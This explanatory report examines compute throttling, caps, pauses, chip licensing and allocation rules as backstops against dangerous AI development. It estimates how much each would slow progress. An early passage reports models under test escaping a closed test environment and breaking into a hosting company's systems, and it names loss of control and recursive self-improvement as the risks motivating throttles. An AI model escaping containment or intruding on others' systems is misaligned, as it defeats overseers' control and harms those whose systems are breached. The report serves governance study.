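# Compute throttling as a backstop against dangerous AI development: feasibility and political legitimacy

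## What is compute throttling, and why keep it as a backstop?

Compute throttling is a deliberate reduction of the computing power, or "compute", available for AI development. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres, and developers need it both to build AI models and to run them. A throttle might remove a fifth of it, or nearly all. To keep throttling as a backstop, a government, or several together, would prepare it in advance and use it only if the ordinary safeguards around AI failed.

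Advocates of such a measure worry about failures such as a model acting outside its developer's control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. The first has already happened. In July 2026, it emerged that models OpenAI was testing had escaped a closed-off test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

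### How much compute there is

A model learns during training, when computers process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The largest run listed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer runs are probably bigger. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas and called the run its largest ever, though Axios gave no FLOP count. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If Grok 4 was typical of its time, that rate would put the largest runs of late 2026 near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but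 this is an extrapolation, and nobody has published a measurement.

Developers spend only a small part of their research compute budget on the runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training of its released models. Most of the rest went to experiments (trials of new methods at various scales), generating artificial training data, and unreleased models. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for 23 and 12 percent of research compute spending, respectively. These are shares of spending, and experiments' share of the actual computation may be lower because they tend to leave chips idle more often.

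Compute is also used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests or do tasks. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of that year, its fleet had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute then, so a throttle on those five alone would leave many chips for others to rent.

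The largest single site by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Colossus 2 second by electrical power, at about 946 megawatts, behind a campus that Amazon operates for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. These figures are outside estimates, and a site of this size may serve many users and jobs at once. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

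### Throttle, cap, pause, shutdown

Public debate often confuses four measures with one another. They are easier to picture at a single site, so suppose that one developer had sole use of Colossus 2.

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Denain and Wu assume that such chips achieve perhaps 15 to 35 percent of their peak in ordinary training. At that rate, 1.5 million H100s could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in roughly 11 to 26 days. A throttle that took away nine in ten chips would stretch the same run to roughly four to nine months. Experiments would also slow down, because they compete for the remaining chips. The developer could still train any model it could have trained before, but it would take longer. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a worldwide throttle of this sort, which he calls a "soft pause".

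A compute cap is a fixed upper limit on the compute for one training run or for one developer. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, our developer could not repeat Grok 4 at any speed, but it could still use all its chips for smaller runs and experiments, where most research spending goes. A cap on the developer's total compute has the same effect as a throttle if it is set below what the developer already uses, which is one reason people confuse caps with throttles.

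A pause is a temporary stop to the training of more capable models. It doesn't require slowing or shutting down any chips. During a pause, the developer could use all of Colossus 2 for inference, and its customers might notice only that no new model appeared. A pause can depend solely on a company's word, as Anthropic's recent delay of its next training run does, or a government can enforce one by cutting the compute.

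A full shutdown stops existing models as well as the development of new ones. A throttle on development is meant to let people keep using existing models, but the same chips can both develop models and run them. If a government had halved OpenAI's 2025 fleet of chips without restricting how the rest were used, OpenAI would have decided how to divide the cut between research and service to paying customers, and might have taken all of it from one. The closer a throttle comes to total, the less choice a company has, and a near-total throttle on all AI chips is hard to distinguish from a shutdown.

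### Holding a throttle in reserve

Developers test models before release, monitor them in use and secure their computers against intruders. Where regulators exist, they check that developers do so. A backstop is a measure that takes effect after all these defences have failed. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers as a backstop, halting trading when an index falls by a set percentage. The breakers do nothing on most days, but exchanges have to write the rule, choose the trigger and build the switch in advance.

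A throttle would need the same groundwork. Somebody has to know where the chips are, have a tested way to restrict them and the legal authority to do so, and have some agreement on what evidence would justify it. This preparation costs money, and inspections may expose commercial secrets, but AI development can continue at full speed while it happens. The serious disruption would come from using the throttle, which would stop research and perhaps services too.

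Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable successors. This is an ordinary safeguard, because it applies whether or not anything has gone wrong. By contrast, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US for tools that could be held in reserve and used to slow AI if needed.

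One reason to hold a throttle in reserve is that the drawbacks of using it are certain and the danger is not. Another is that a limit on compute becomes less effective the longer it stays in force, because algorithms improve and developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability. A throttle applied years too early might have lost much of its effect by the time anyone needed it.

Waiting has its own drawbacks, though. New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so whoever controls the throttle has to keep extending it to more chips and data centers. The warning may also come late or be ambiguous. A throttle held in reserve might do some good without being used, if developers took more care because they believed it would follow a disaster.

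### Why compute is the proposed lever

AI capabilities depend on data, algorithms, compute and the skilled people who combine them. In principle, a government could slow progress by limiting any of these. The argument for choosing compute owes much to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), whose contributors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They named four properties that set compute apart: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is very concentrated. They listed changing the overall pace of AI progress as one possible use of control over compute, but said they disagreed about which such policies were desirable.

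Frontier training is detectable because of its size. It takes thousands of chips in one place, and these need buildings, cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI finds such sites from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its *AI data centers* reports that its public database covered 86 of them by September 2026, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. That is a lot for a nonprofit without powers of inspection, but it leaves more than half of the total unlocated. Epoch AI says that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and can add up to a significant amount of power. Photographs of a site's cooling equipment also don't show what its chips are doing.

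Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects, and whoever controls them can keep others from using them. Some leading developers already depend on chips that other companies control. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Exclusion is harder to enforce across borders. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, yet in 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

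Limits on chips, megawatts or FLOP are easy to state and check, at least on paper, because all three can be counted. But they measure scale, which is an imperfect guide to danger. Sastry and colleagues point to narrow models that need little compute and could still do serious harm. They recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any controls, so a throttle that followed their advice would not reach such models.

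Compute differs most from the other inputs in its supply chain. Nvidia designs the largest share of AI chips. Google designs its own with Broadcom, which shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimates. Both companies depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their chips, and TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Sastry and colleagues describe the chain as highly inelastic, meaning that output cannot rise quickly to make up a shortfall. Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. China has its own supply in Huawei's Ascend chips, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger,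 in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Pausing chip factories would restrict only new chips. The 1.5 million H100-equivalents in Memphis would keep running, so a throttle meant to act within days needs some control over hardware already installed.

The other inputs are much harder to control. Data is easy to copy, and any number of developers can use the same files at once. Algorithms are ideas that spread through publications, rumours and the study of rivals' models, and nobody can recall one once it is out. Skilled people can take their knowledge to other employers or countries, and banning them from working would restrict personal liberty far more directly than limiting hardware would.

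### What is in dispute

This leaves open whether a throttle would work, who would be entitled to order one, and whether anyone would go through with it. Whether it would work depends on how far better algorithms can make up for missing chips, and on whether rivals such as the United States and China could each check that the other had cut back. Who would be entitled to order it is a question of political legitimacy, which means the justified authority to impose a rule on people, not just the power to do so. A single government or a few cloud companies might be able to switch off chips that people in many countries rely on, without giving those people a say. A threat to throttle is credible only if its target believes the threatener would prefer to act when the moment came. If nothing were ready to replace what the throttle took away, the target might reasonably expect the threatener to back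 down.

As of early December 2026, AI developers themselves are asking for limits. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the US government should have the power to temporarily halt advanced AI development. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Amodei had published a first appeal in September, but the eleven weeks after it brought no new laws and no real enforcement, according to the Axios column reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

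## How could compute be throttled?

To carry out the temporary halt Amodei has in mind, the US government would need both the legal power and a practical way to take compute away from AI development. Some proposals would make chips stop working without regular permission. Others would limit what a company may do with its chips. Engineers would first have to build the chip controls. Rules for companies could start sooner, but someone would have to check what the chips are doing.

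### A weekly licence for AI chips

The largest cut is the "soft pause" in Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), an essay on favouring defensive technologies over dangerous ones. It would reduce the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. The pause might begin, for example, after signs that an AI close to superintelligence was starting to risk a catastrophe. Buterin would rather make the people who use, supply and build AI legally liable for the damage it does, and would support the pause only if convinced that liability was too weak.

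One way to prepare for such a pause is to make owners register their hardware and prove where it is. Buterin also describes a more advanced version that builds the control into the machines. Manufacturers would fit industrial-scale AI hardware with a trusted security chip, which would let the hardware keep running only if it received a digital signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. A digital signature is a short string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Owners would notice nothing in weeks when all three bodies signed, but any one body could start the pause by withholding its signature.

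Because the signatures would not specify a machine, the three bodies could not keep a hospital's machines running without also authorising every other machine in the world, including those of an army or a favoured company. This is a large part of why Buterin prefers a technical control to a legal order. He expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any safety rule, and he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI. He also objects to plans in which one country wins the race and then limits everyone else's chips. If limits are necessary, he wants them to apply equally to all countries.

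Hardware licensing could be more selective than this. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* uses the term "offline licensing" for any cryptographic system in which chips need a regulator's authorisation before they can operate. If each chip needed its own authorisation, a regulator could switch off a fifth of them, or spare those used by hospitals or the army. Buterin gives up this finer control to rule out exemptions. Simulations in Ma and Forzani's *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) show that small changes to a chip's design would also make it possible to slow its AI work by degrees instead of stopping it.

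Once the machines were in place, the soft pause would begin within about a week, as the last valid signatures ran out. It would stop existing services too, because a data centre's machines could neither train nor run models without signatures. The pause is soft only because some computers elsewhere would keep working. Buterin would leave consumer hardware alone, which is why he aims for 90 to 99 percent and not 100, and people could still run small models on laptops and home graphics cards. He thinks the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would create strong pressure against extending the scheme to consumers. However, a cyberattack, a lost key or a political quarrel at one of the three bodies could interrupt the signatures and stop the world's AI data centres when AI posed no danger.

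Existing hardware is a bigger obstacle, because today's data centres don't need anyone's signature to run. If every new machine had the security chip from tomorrow and the world's AI computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, the new machines would make up 90 percent of the total after about two and a half years and 99 percent after about five. Refitting or retiring old machines would shorten the wait, but a pause before then would need some other way to stop the older chips. Buterin calls the scheme a temporary stopgap, because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. Reaching the top of his target range by adding new machines alone would take about as long.

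### Limits on training runs

Governments could limit the size of companies' training runs instead of stopping the chips themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that would do this. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would apply stricter rules to larger runs.

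| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal, unless the coalition grants an exception |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Illegal, unless the coalition grants an exception |

For a run in the monitored range, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give the coalition's staff supervised access to its training data, and estimate the run's total FLOP. It could use only methods on an approved list. The coalition could order the run stopped midway if the model showed worrying abilities.

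These limits are low by current standards. The Grok 4 run was about 500 times as large as the biggest run the draft would allow. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its V3 model, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft uses compute as a stand-in and leaves a wide margin. Part of the margin allows for better algorithms. For the same reason, the draft bans research into more efficient ways of training general-purpose models. The coalition could allow larger runs for purposes it judged safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

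Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned from its initial mass of data. Without a separate limit on it, developers could keep improving the models they already have. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of these. A treaty could hardly stop people from running their copies, but it could stop them from making large changes. The draft therefore counts any new training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training.

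Nobody can enforce a limit on training without knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. The register would list the chips' location, type and number, with serial numbers where possible, and countries would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the coalition's approval. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

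Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long a cluster of that size would take to reach their limits. An H100 can perform nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision number format that speeds up training, and they assume that it achieves half of this in practice. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, reaching 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. An unregistered cluster could therefore reach the monitored range in a week, but would be an impractical way to reach the banned one. Scher and colleagues describe their assumptions as optimistic. With a more precise number format and the 15 to 35 percent of peak speed that Denain and Wu assume for ordinary training, the cluster would take three to seven weeks to reach the first limit and roughly six to thirteen years to reach the second.

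Under the same optimistic assumptions, a large site such as Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 11 minutes. Registering such a site does little unless someone can also see what its chips are doing. The draft would place inspectors on site and require owners to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify.

People could keep using existing AI models, because registered data centres would go on running them. The draft sets no fixed limit on compute for inference, so it is a compute cap rather than a throttle. One clause, which resembles a backstop, would let the head of the coalition's technical body tighten the FLOP limits immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change would last 30 days, and extending it would require both the United States and China to agree.

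Apart from that clause, Scher and colleagues want limits to start as soon as governments will accept them, rather than be held in reserve, and to last until superintelligence can be built safely, which might take decades. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when models will become dangerous, and that a limit on training comes too late once a dangerous model exists. Governments would then have to control inference too, which would require much more intrusive checks on what people do with AI. This is a serious objection to any backstop that acts only on training. Buterin's weekly signatures could stop a dangerous model from running in data centres, but would also stop every harmless model there.

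### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

A throttle could also leave every chip running and control how companies allocate them. The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, proposed this in *How to pace the US frontier*, its August 2026 response to the letter from employees of AI developers. The US government would require each frontier developer to devote, for example, at least 70 percent of its compute to inference for outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for all work on making models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI systems that help with research.

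At the end of 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 850,000, for research of all kinds. Under the proposed floors, it would use about 1.19 million to serve customers and 425,000 for published safety research, leaving 85,000 for improving models. OpenAI could sell its customers more than before while its capabilities research shrank by up to 90%.

Companies would have to publish because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. Much research is both, and companies understand their own work better than outsiders do. If a company has to publish its results and code, it has little reason to use that compute to make its models more capable, since it would bear the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But publication could make the safety research worse, because a company may avoid testing its best models if it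 would have to reveal how they work. The AI Futures Project proposes letting researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold sensitive details. It also proposes starting with a floor of perhaps 5 percent, low enough that companies could do little harm even if they misused all of it, and raising it once the rules seemed to be working.

The customer floor has a different loophole. A developer could sell inference to a friendly company, which would use it to generate training data and send the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on their customers' data. Auditors with the same access as senior employees would check that the inference was really for outside customers. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh enough, but the group would prefer to have auditors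 too.

If the government raised the customer floor to 100 percent, developers would face a full pause, in which they could use their compute to serve customers or leave it idle but could not train new models. The public would keep its chatbots and coding assistants. Companies might generate training data to use after the pause, and their staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. The AI Futures Project regards the full pause as a stopgap that is simple enough to impose quickly and would last until the government has rules that allow some training to resume.

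One drawback of a percentage limit is that it allows more compute as the developer's fleet grows. If the fleet doubled every nine months, 5 percent of it would equal half of the original fleet after about two and a half years. A developer that had spent half its compute on research would then have as much for improving its models as it had for all its research before the rule. As a partial answer, the AI Futures Project proposes that the government regularly measure the capabilities of frontier models, including unreleased ones, and change the percentages if progress is too fast.

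The group also offers an alternative to the floors that restricts models instead of compute. Companies could use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much milder rule of the same kind. Whichever rule a government chose, auditors would have to judge which uses of AI count as research, and companies would have reasons to dispute their judgement.

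### A cap and a tax on research compute

A fixed limit on research compute would not rise as a company grows, as a percentage limit would. Calero argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that governments should cap the total compute each company may use for research and development in a year. The cap would cover experiments, failed runs, final training runs and any other computing that the company controls and that benefits its research. Just below the cap, a progressive tax would make each additional unit of research compute more expensive than the last. The tax would start high enough to spare small companies. A separate cap on the size of any single training run would serve as a backstop if companies got round the other rules.

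These measures don't restrict inference, so existing services would continue. Calero does propose taxing the use of highly capable models, but as a separate measure to slow job losses.

He targets research as a whole because final training runs are only a small part of it, and developers find most of their better algorithms in the rest. If a rule limited only final runs, developers could keep improving their algorithms and get a more capable model out of every run the rule still allowed.

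Calero doesn't propose figures for the cap or the tax, so suppose that the cap is the equivalent of 500,000 H100s working all year and that the tax starts at 100,000. A company using 850,000 H100-equivalents for research would have to withdraw 350,000 of them, however much it was willing to pay. It would pay no tax on the first 100,000 and a rising rate on the next 400,000. But it could put its whole allowance into one training run. At 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed, 500,000 H100s could perform between 2.4 × 10²⁷ and 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, roughly five to eleven times as much as the Grok 4 run. The separate cap on single runs is meant to prevent this.

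Caps and taxes suit different kinds of harm. A cap lets a government decide how much compute companies use, but not what the limit will cost them. Calero recommends it for dangers that might appear suddenly at some level of capability, such as a model that no longer does what its developers want. He prefers a tax for harms that grow smoothly, such as social changes that people need time to adapt to. A tax makes the cost to companies more predictable and lets them continue the research they value most, but its effect weakens as better algorithms make companies willing to pay more for compute. Calero would also raise the cap for any company that could show regulators how it would manage faster progress safely, which would give companies a commercial reason to invest in safety.

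A limit on research compute works slowly. A company that runs fewer experiments this year will have worse methods next year than it otherwise would, but it can still train a large model now with its existing methods. The cap on single runs would have a more immediate effect. In an emergency, most of the initial slowdown would therefore have to come from this cap, which Calero treats as a backstop.

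A company might also disguise research as inference. As a rough check, Calero suggests subtracting the company's inference from its total compute and comparing the remainder with the research it reports. This fails if the company lies about its inference, but a large training run is harder to disguise. Companies could also split into several firms, each with its own allowance, unless regulators added up the compute of related firms. Even if everyone obeyed, the cap would hold back only the leading companies, and others could catch up. Whether that is a drawback depends on the danger, and it would be worse for risks that grow with the number of companies that have dangerous models.

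Somebody would also have to decide when to tighten the limits, and governments tend to decide more slowly than AI research moves. Calero suggests setting triggers in advance so that the limits tighten automatically, much as circuit breakers halt trading on a stock exchange. If the worry were recursive self-improvement, for example, the trigger could be a sharp rise in the share of compute that companies use to run AI for their own research.

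### Cutting the electricity

Cutting the electricity supply might seem a simpler way to throttle compute, since chips stop without power. Grid operators must constantly balance supply and demand, and in an emergency they can order customers to use less power or cut them off. In Texas, Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more to have equipment for reducing their demand when the grid operator orders it in an emergency. Some large data centres therefore either have the means to cut their power use quickly or will have to install them.

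Grid operators' emergency powers are less well suited to throttling compute. They exist to prevent blackouts, and it is doubtful that an operator could lawfully use them against a dangerous AI model, so lawmakers would probably have to extend them. Emergency cuts usually last for hours, whereas a throttle might have to last for months. Data centres also tend to have backup generators, and some AI developers have built their own power supply, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. Switching to on-site generators relieves demand on the grid but keeps the chips running, so an order meant to stop AI development would have to cover the generators as well.

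A threshold of 75 megawatts would also miss a lot of compute. A site just below the threshold could hold nearly 120,000 H100-equivalents if it had as much computing power per megawatt as Epoch AI's estimates imply for Colossus 2. That is more than 7,000 times the size of the clusters that the MIRI draft would put on a register.

Officials couldn't use a power cut to stop only training or only inference either. A full cut would stop both, and a partial one would leave the site's owner to choose between them. Calero opposes moratoriums on data centres for much the same reason. They would affect the use of existing models as much as the development of new ones, as well as specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Cutting the power could still be useful as an emergency stop at the largest sites while officials arranged something more selective. In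 the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues would instead measure electricity use to help find hidden chips and check what registered sites are doing.

### What could start now

Rules on how companies use their chips need no new hardware. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could impose a pause on US companies today with little preparation, although some of the project's proposals may require an act of Congress. Calero's caps and taxes could rely on the records of compute use that companies already keep for their own purposes. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as research, which could take a while for borderline cases such as using models to generate training data.

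The MIRI treaty could work with today's chips, because human inspectors would do the job that secure hardware might do later. Scher and colleagues think governments could find the largest data centres in days or weeks. They also consider phasing the treaty in, with countries declaring sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those of more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. They admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find, and their own threshold is well below that. The obstacle to starting now is political, since they acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to sign one.

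Hardware licensing is further off. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) collected eleven mechanisms for a "Compute Pause Button", including offline licensing and chips that enforce a FLOP limit by themselves. They concede that some of the mechanisms are not ready to use, particularly those that involve changes to hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a capable state with much to lose if caught, though less secure versions might take only months. They are optimistic that engineers could then refit existing chips within one to two years, provided that governments were already tracking them. Governments could therefore bring a hardware throttle closer by starting a register of chips before the controls are ready.

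Measures that a government can take quickly at home may be much harder to arrange between countries. China might not trust auditors chosen by the United States, and the two would need time to agree on others. The AI Futures Project warns that if an international slowdown came without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily, because softer rules would be hard to set up quickly and robustly enough. It hopes that refitting chips to run only inference would make the shutdown unnecessary, but someone would have to develop a way to do that first.

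For this reason, the group wants governments and companies to try mild versions of its rules now, beginning with a floor of 5 to 20 percent for published safety research, and to choose auditors in advance. Its members disagree about how good it would be to slow AI development sharply today, but they all support pilots, so that officials don't have to learn how to audit a company's compute during an emergency.

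## How much would less compute slow dangerous AI development?

A developer that lost 90 percent of its chips would probably not take ten times as long to reach a dangerous capability, because it could partly make up for the loss with better methods. But it finds better methods by running experiments, which also need compute. The delay therefore depends on which uses of compute the throttle restricts.

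### Compute and better methods

A model's capability depends on its training compute and on algorithmic efficiency, or how much the developer gets from each operation. Researchers multiply the two to get "effective compute". In a talk to investors that Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown described a model that needs 100 units of compute to train. A method four times as efficient would let Anthropic train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a more capable model that would previously have needed 400. Brown added that such gains build on one another.

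To find such methods, developers train small models with and without a change, then repeat the promising trials at larger scale to see whether the gain persists.

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 1.4 years, so a 90 percent cut would return it to its level about 1.4 years earlier, and a 99 percent cut to its level about 2.9 years earlier.

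Capability would not fall back as far as compute, because developers would keep the more efficient methods they had found. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A 90 percent cut in compute would then undo only about 10 months of that growth, and a 99 percent cut about 20 months. Developers would also keep the models they had already trained.

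How long developers would take to recover from a cut in compute depends on whether compute may grow again. If it stayed at the lower level, they could make up the loss only through more efficient methods. If efficiency tripled each year, that would take about two years after a 90 percent cut and about four after a 99 percent cut. It would take longer if the throttle also reduced experiments.

### How developers divide their compute

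Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. The estimate includes only the run that produced the released version of each model, not the "derisking runs" that developers use to prepare for it. Such figures are rough. Denain and Wu's figure for MiniMax drops from 23 percent to about 12 percent (with a plausible range of 6 to 24) if the company's video models are excluded.

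Anthropic devotes a larger share of its compute to research than OpenAI, which split its 2025 total about evenly between research and inference. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent of it on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The filing doesn't separate final training runs from experiments.

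If all of that 66 percent were used to make models more capable, the AI Futures Project's proposed 5 percent limit would cut the compute for that work by about 92 percent. The real cut would be smaller, because some of this compute already goes to safety research and ordinary office work.

Compute budgets are also growing quickly. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. A throttle that halved the 2026 budget would still leave it about 1.5 times as large as the 2025 budget.

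### How long a compute cap would last

Published estimates of efficiency gains differ widely, so it is uncertain how quickly better methods would weaken a fixed cap, such as the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ FLOP.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software, so if training compute grew fivefold a year, software contributed about another fivefold. Forethought defines software broadly, to include better data and techniques that help a finished model reason, and broader definitions tend to give higher figures. Some estimates put the gain at sixfold a year. Estimates of the yearly drop in compute needed to match a capability that a leading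 model already has are as high as 16-fold to 60-fold.

| Efficiency gain per year | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run is worth after two years, in FLOP at today's efficiency | Time until it is worth a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 years |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 years |
| 16-fold | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 years |

The cap would keep developers below a Grok 4-sized run for more than four years at a threefold annual rate, but for only 18 months at a 60-fold annual rate.

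The highest rates probably overstate how fast efficiency would improve under a worldwide cap. Developers can match an existing capability with less compute partly because they can study the models of whoever reached it first, and the cap would hold back those leaders too. Some new methods also save much more compute in large runs than in small ones, so developers limited to small runs would gain less from them. The MIRI draft's ban on efficiency research would slow the gains further if governments could enforce it.

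Governments could also lower the cap each year. To cancel out a threefold annual gain, they would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. On MIRI's optimistic assumptions, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the original cap, but only 80 days to reach the lower one. Each reduction would therefore make it practical for smaller clusters to exceed the cap.

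### Models of slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues modelled how AI progress would change if compute grew more slowly. They measured capability by "time horizon", a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model can complete on its own half the time. GPT-4's is about four minutes. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

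In their model, time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency improves according to a standard equation in the economics of ideas:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experiment compute, and k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much running more experiments speeds up research. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find as developers use up the easy ones.

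If experiment compute grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to the growth rate of research compute. If the growth rate of compute fell by half, time horizons would double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

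A throttle cuts compute suddenly, whereas Whitfill and colleagues study a change in its growth. Their equation still gives a rough idea of what a sudden cut would do. If λ is 0.5, a 90 percent cut in experiment compute would immediately slow efficiency gains to about a third of their previous rate, and a 99 percent cut would slow them to a tenth. If λ is 1, the same cuts would slow them to a tenth and a hundredth.

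Suppose compute were cut by 90 percent and then resumed growing fivefold a year. In this model, efficiency depends in the long run on the amount of compute available, so capability would end up about 1.4 years behind its old path. This delay is longer than the 10 months calculated earlier because developers would miss out on new methods as well as chips.

The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained the models in its family with the same methods but different amounts of compute. The theory predicts that time horizon plotted against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, forms a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within each family and benchmark, and about 95 percent after an adjustment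 for how well the developers had balanced model size and data. However, the gains seemed to level off for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive. They also inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

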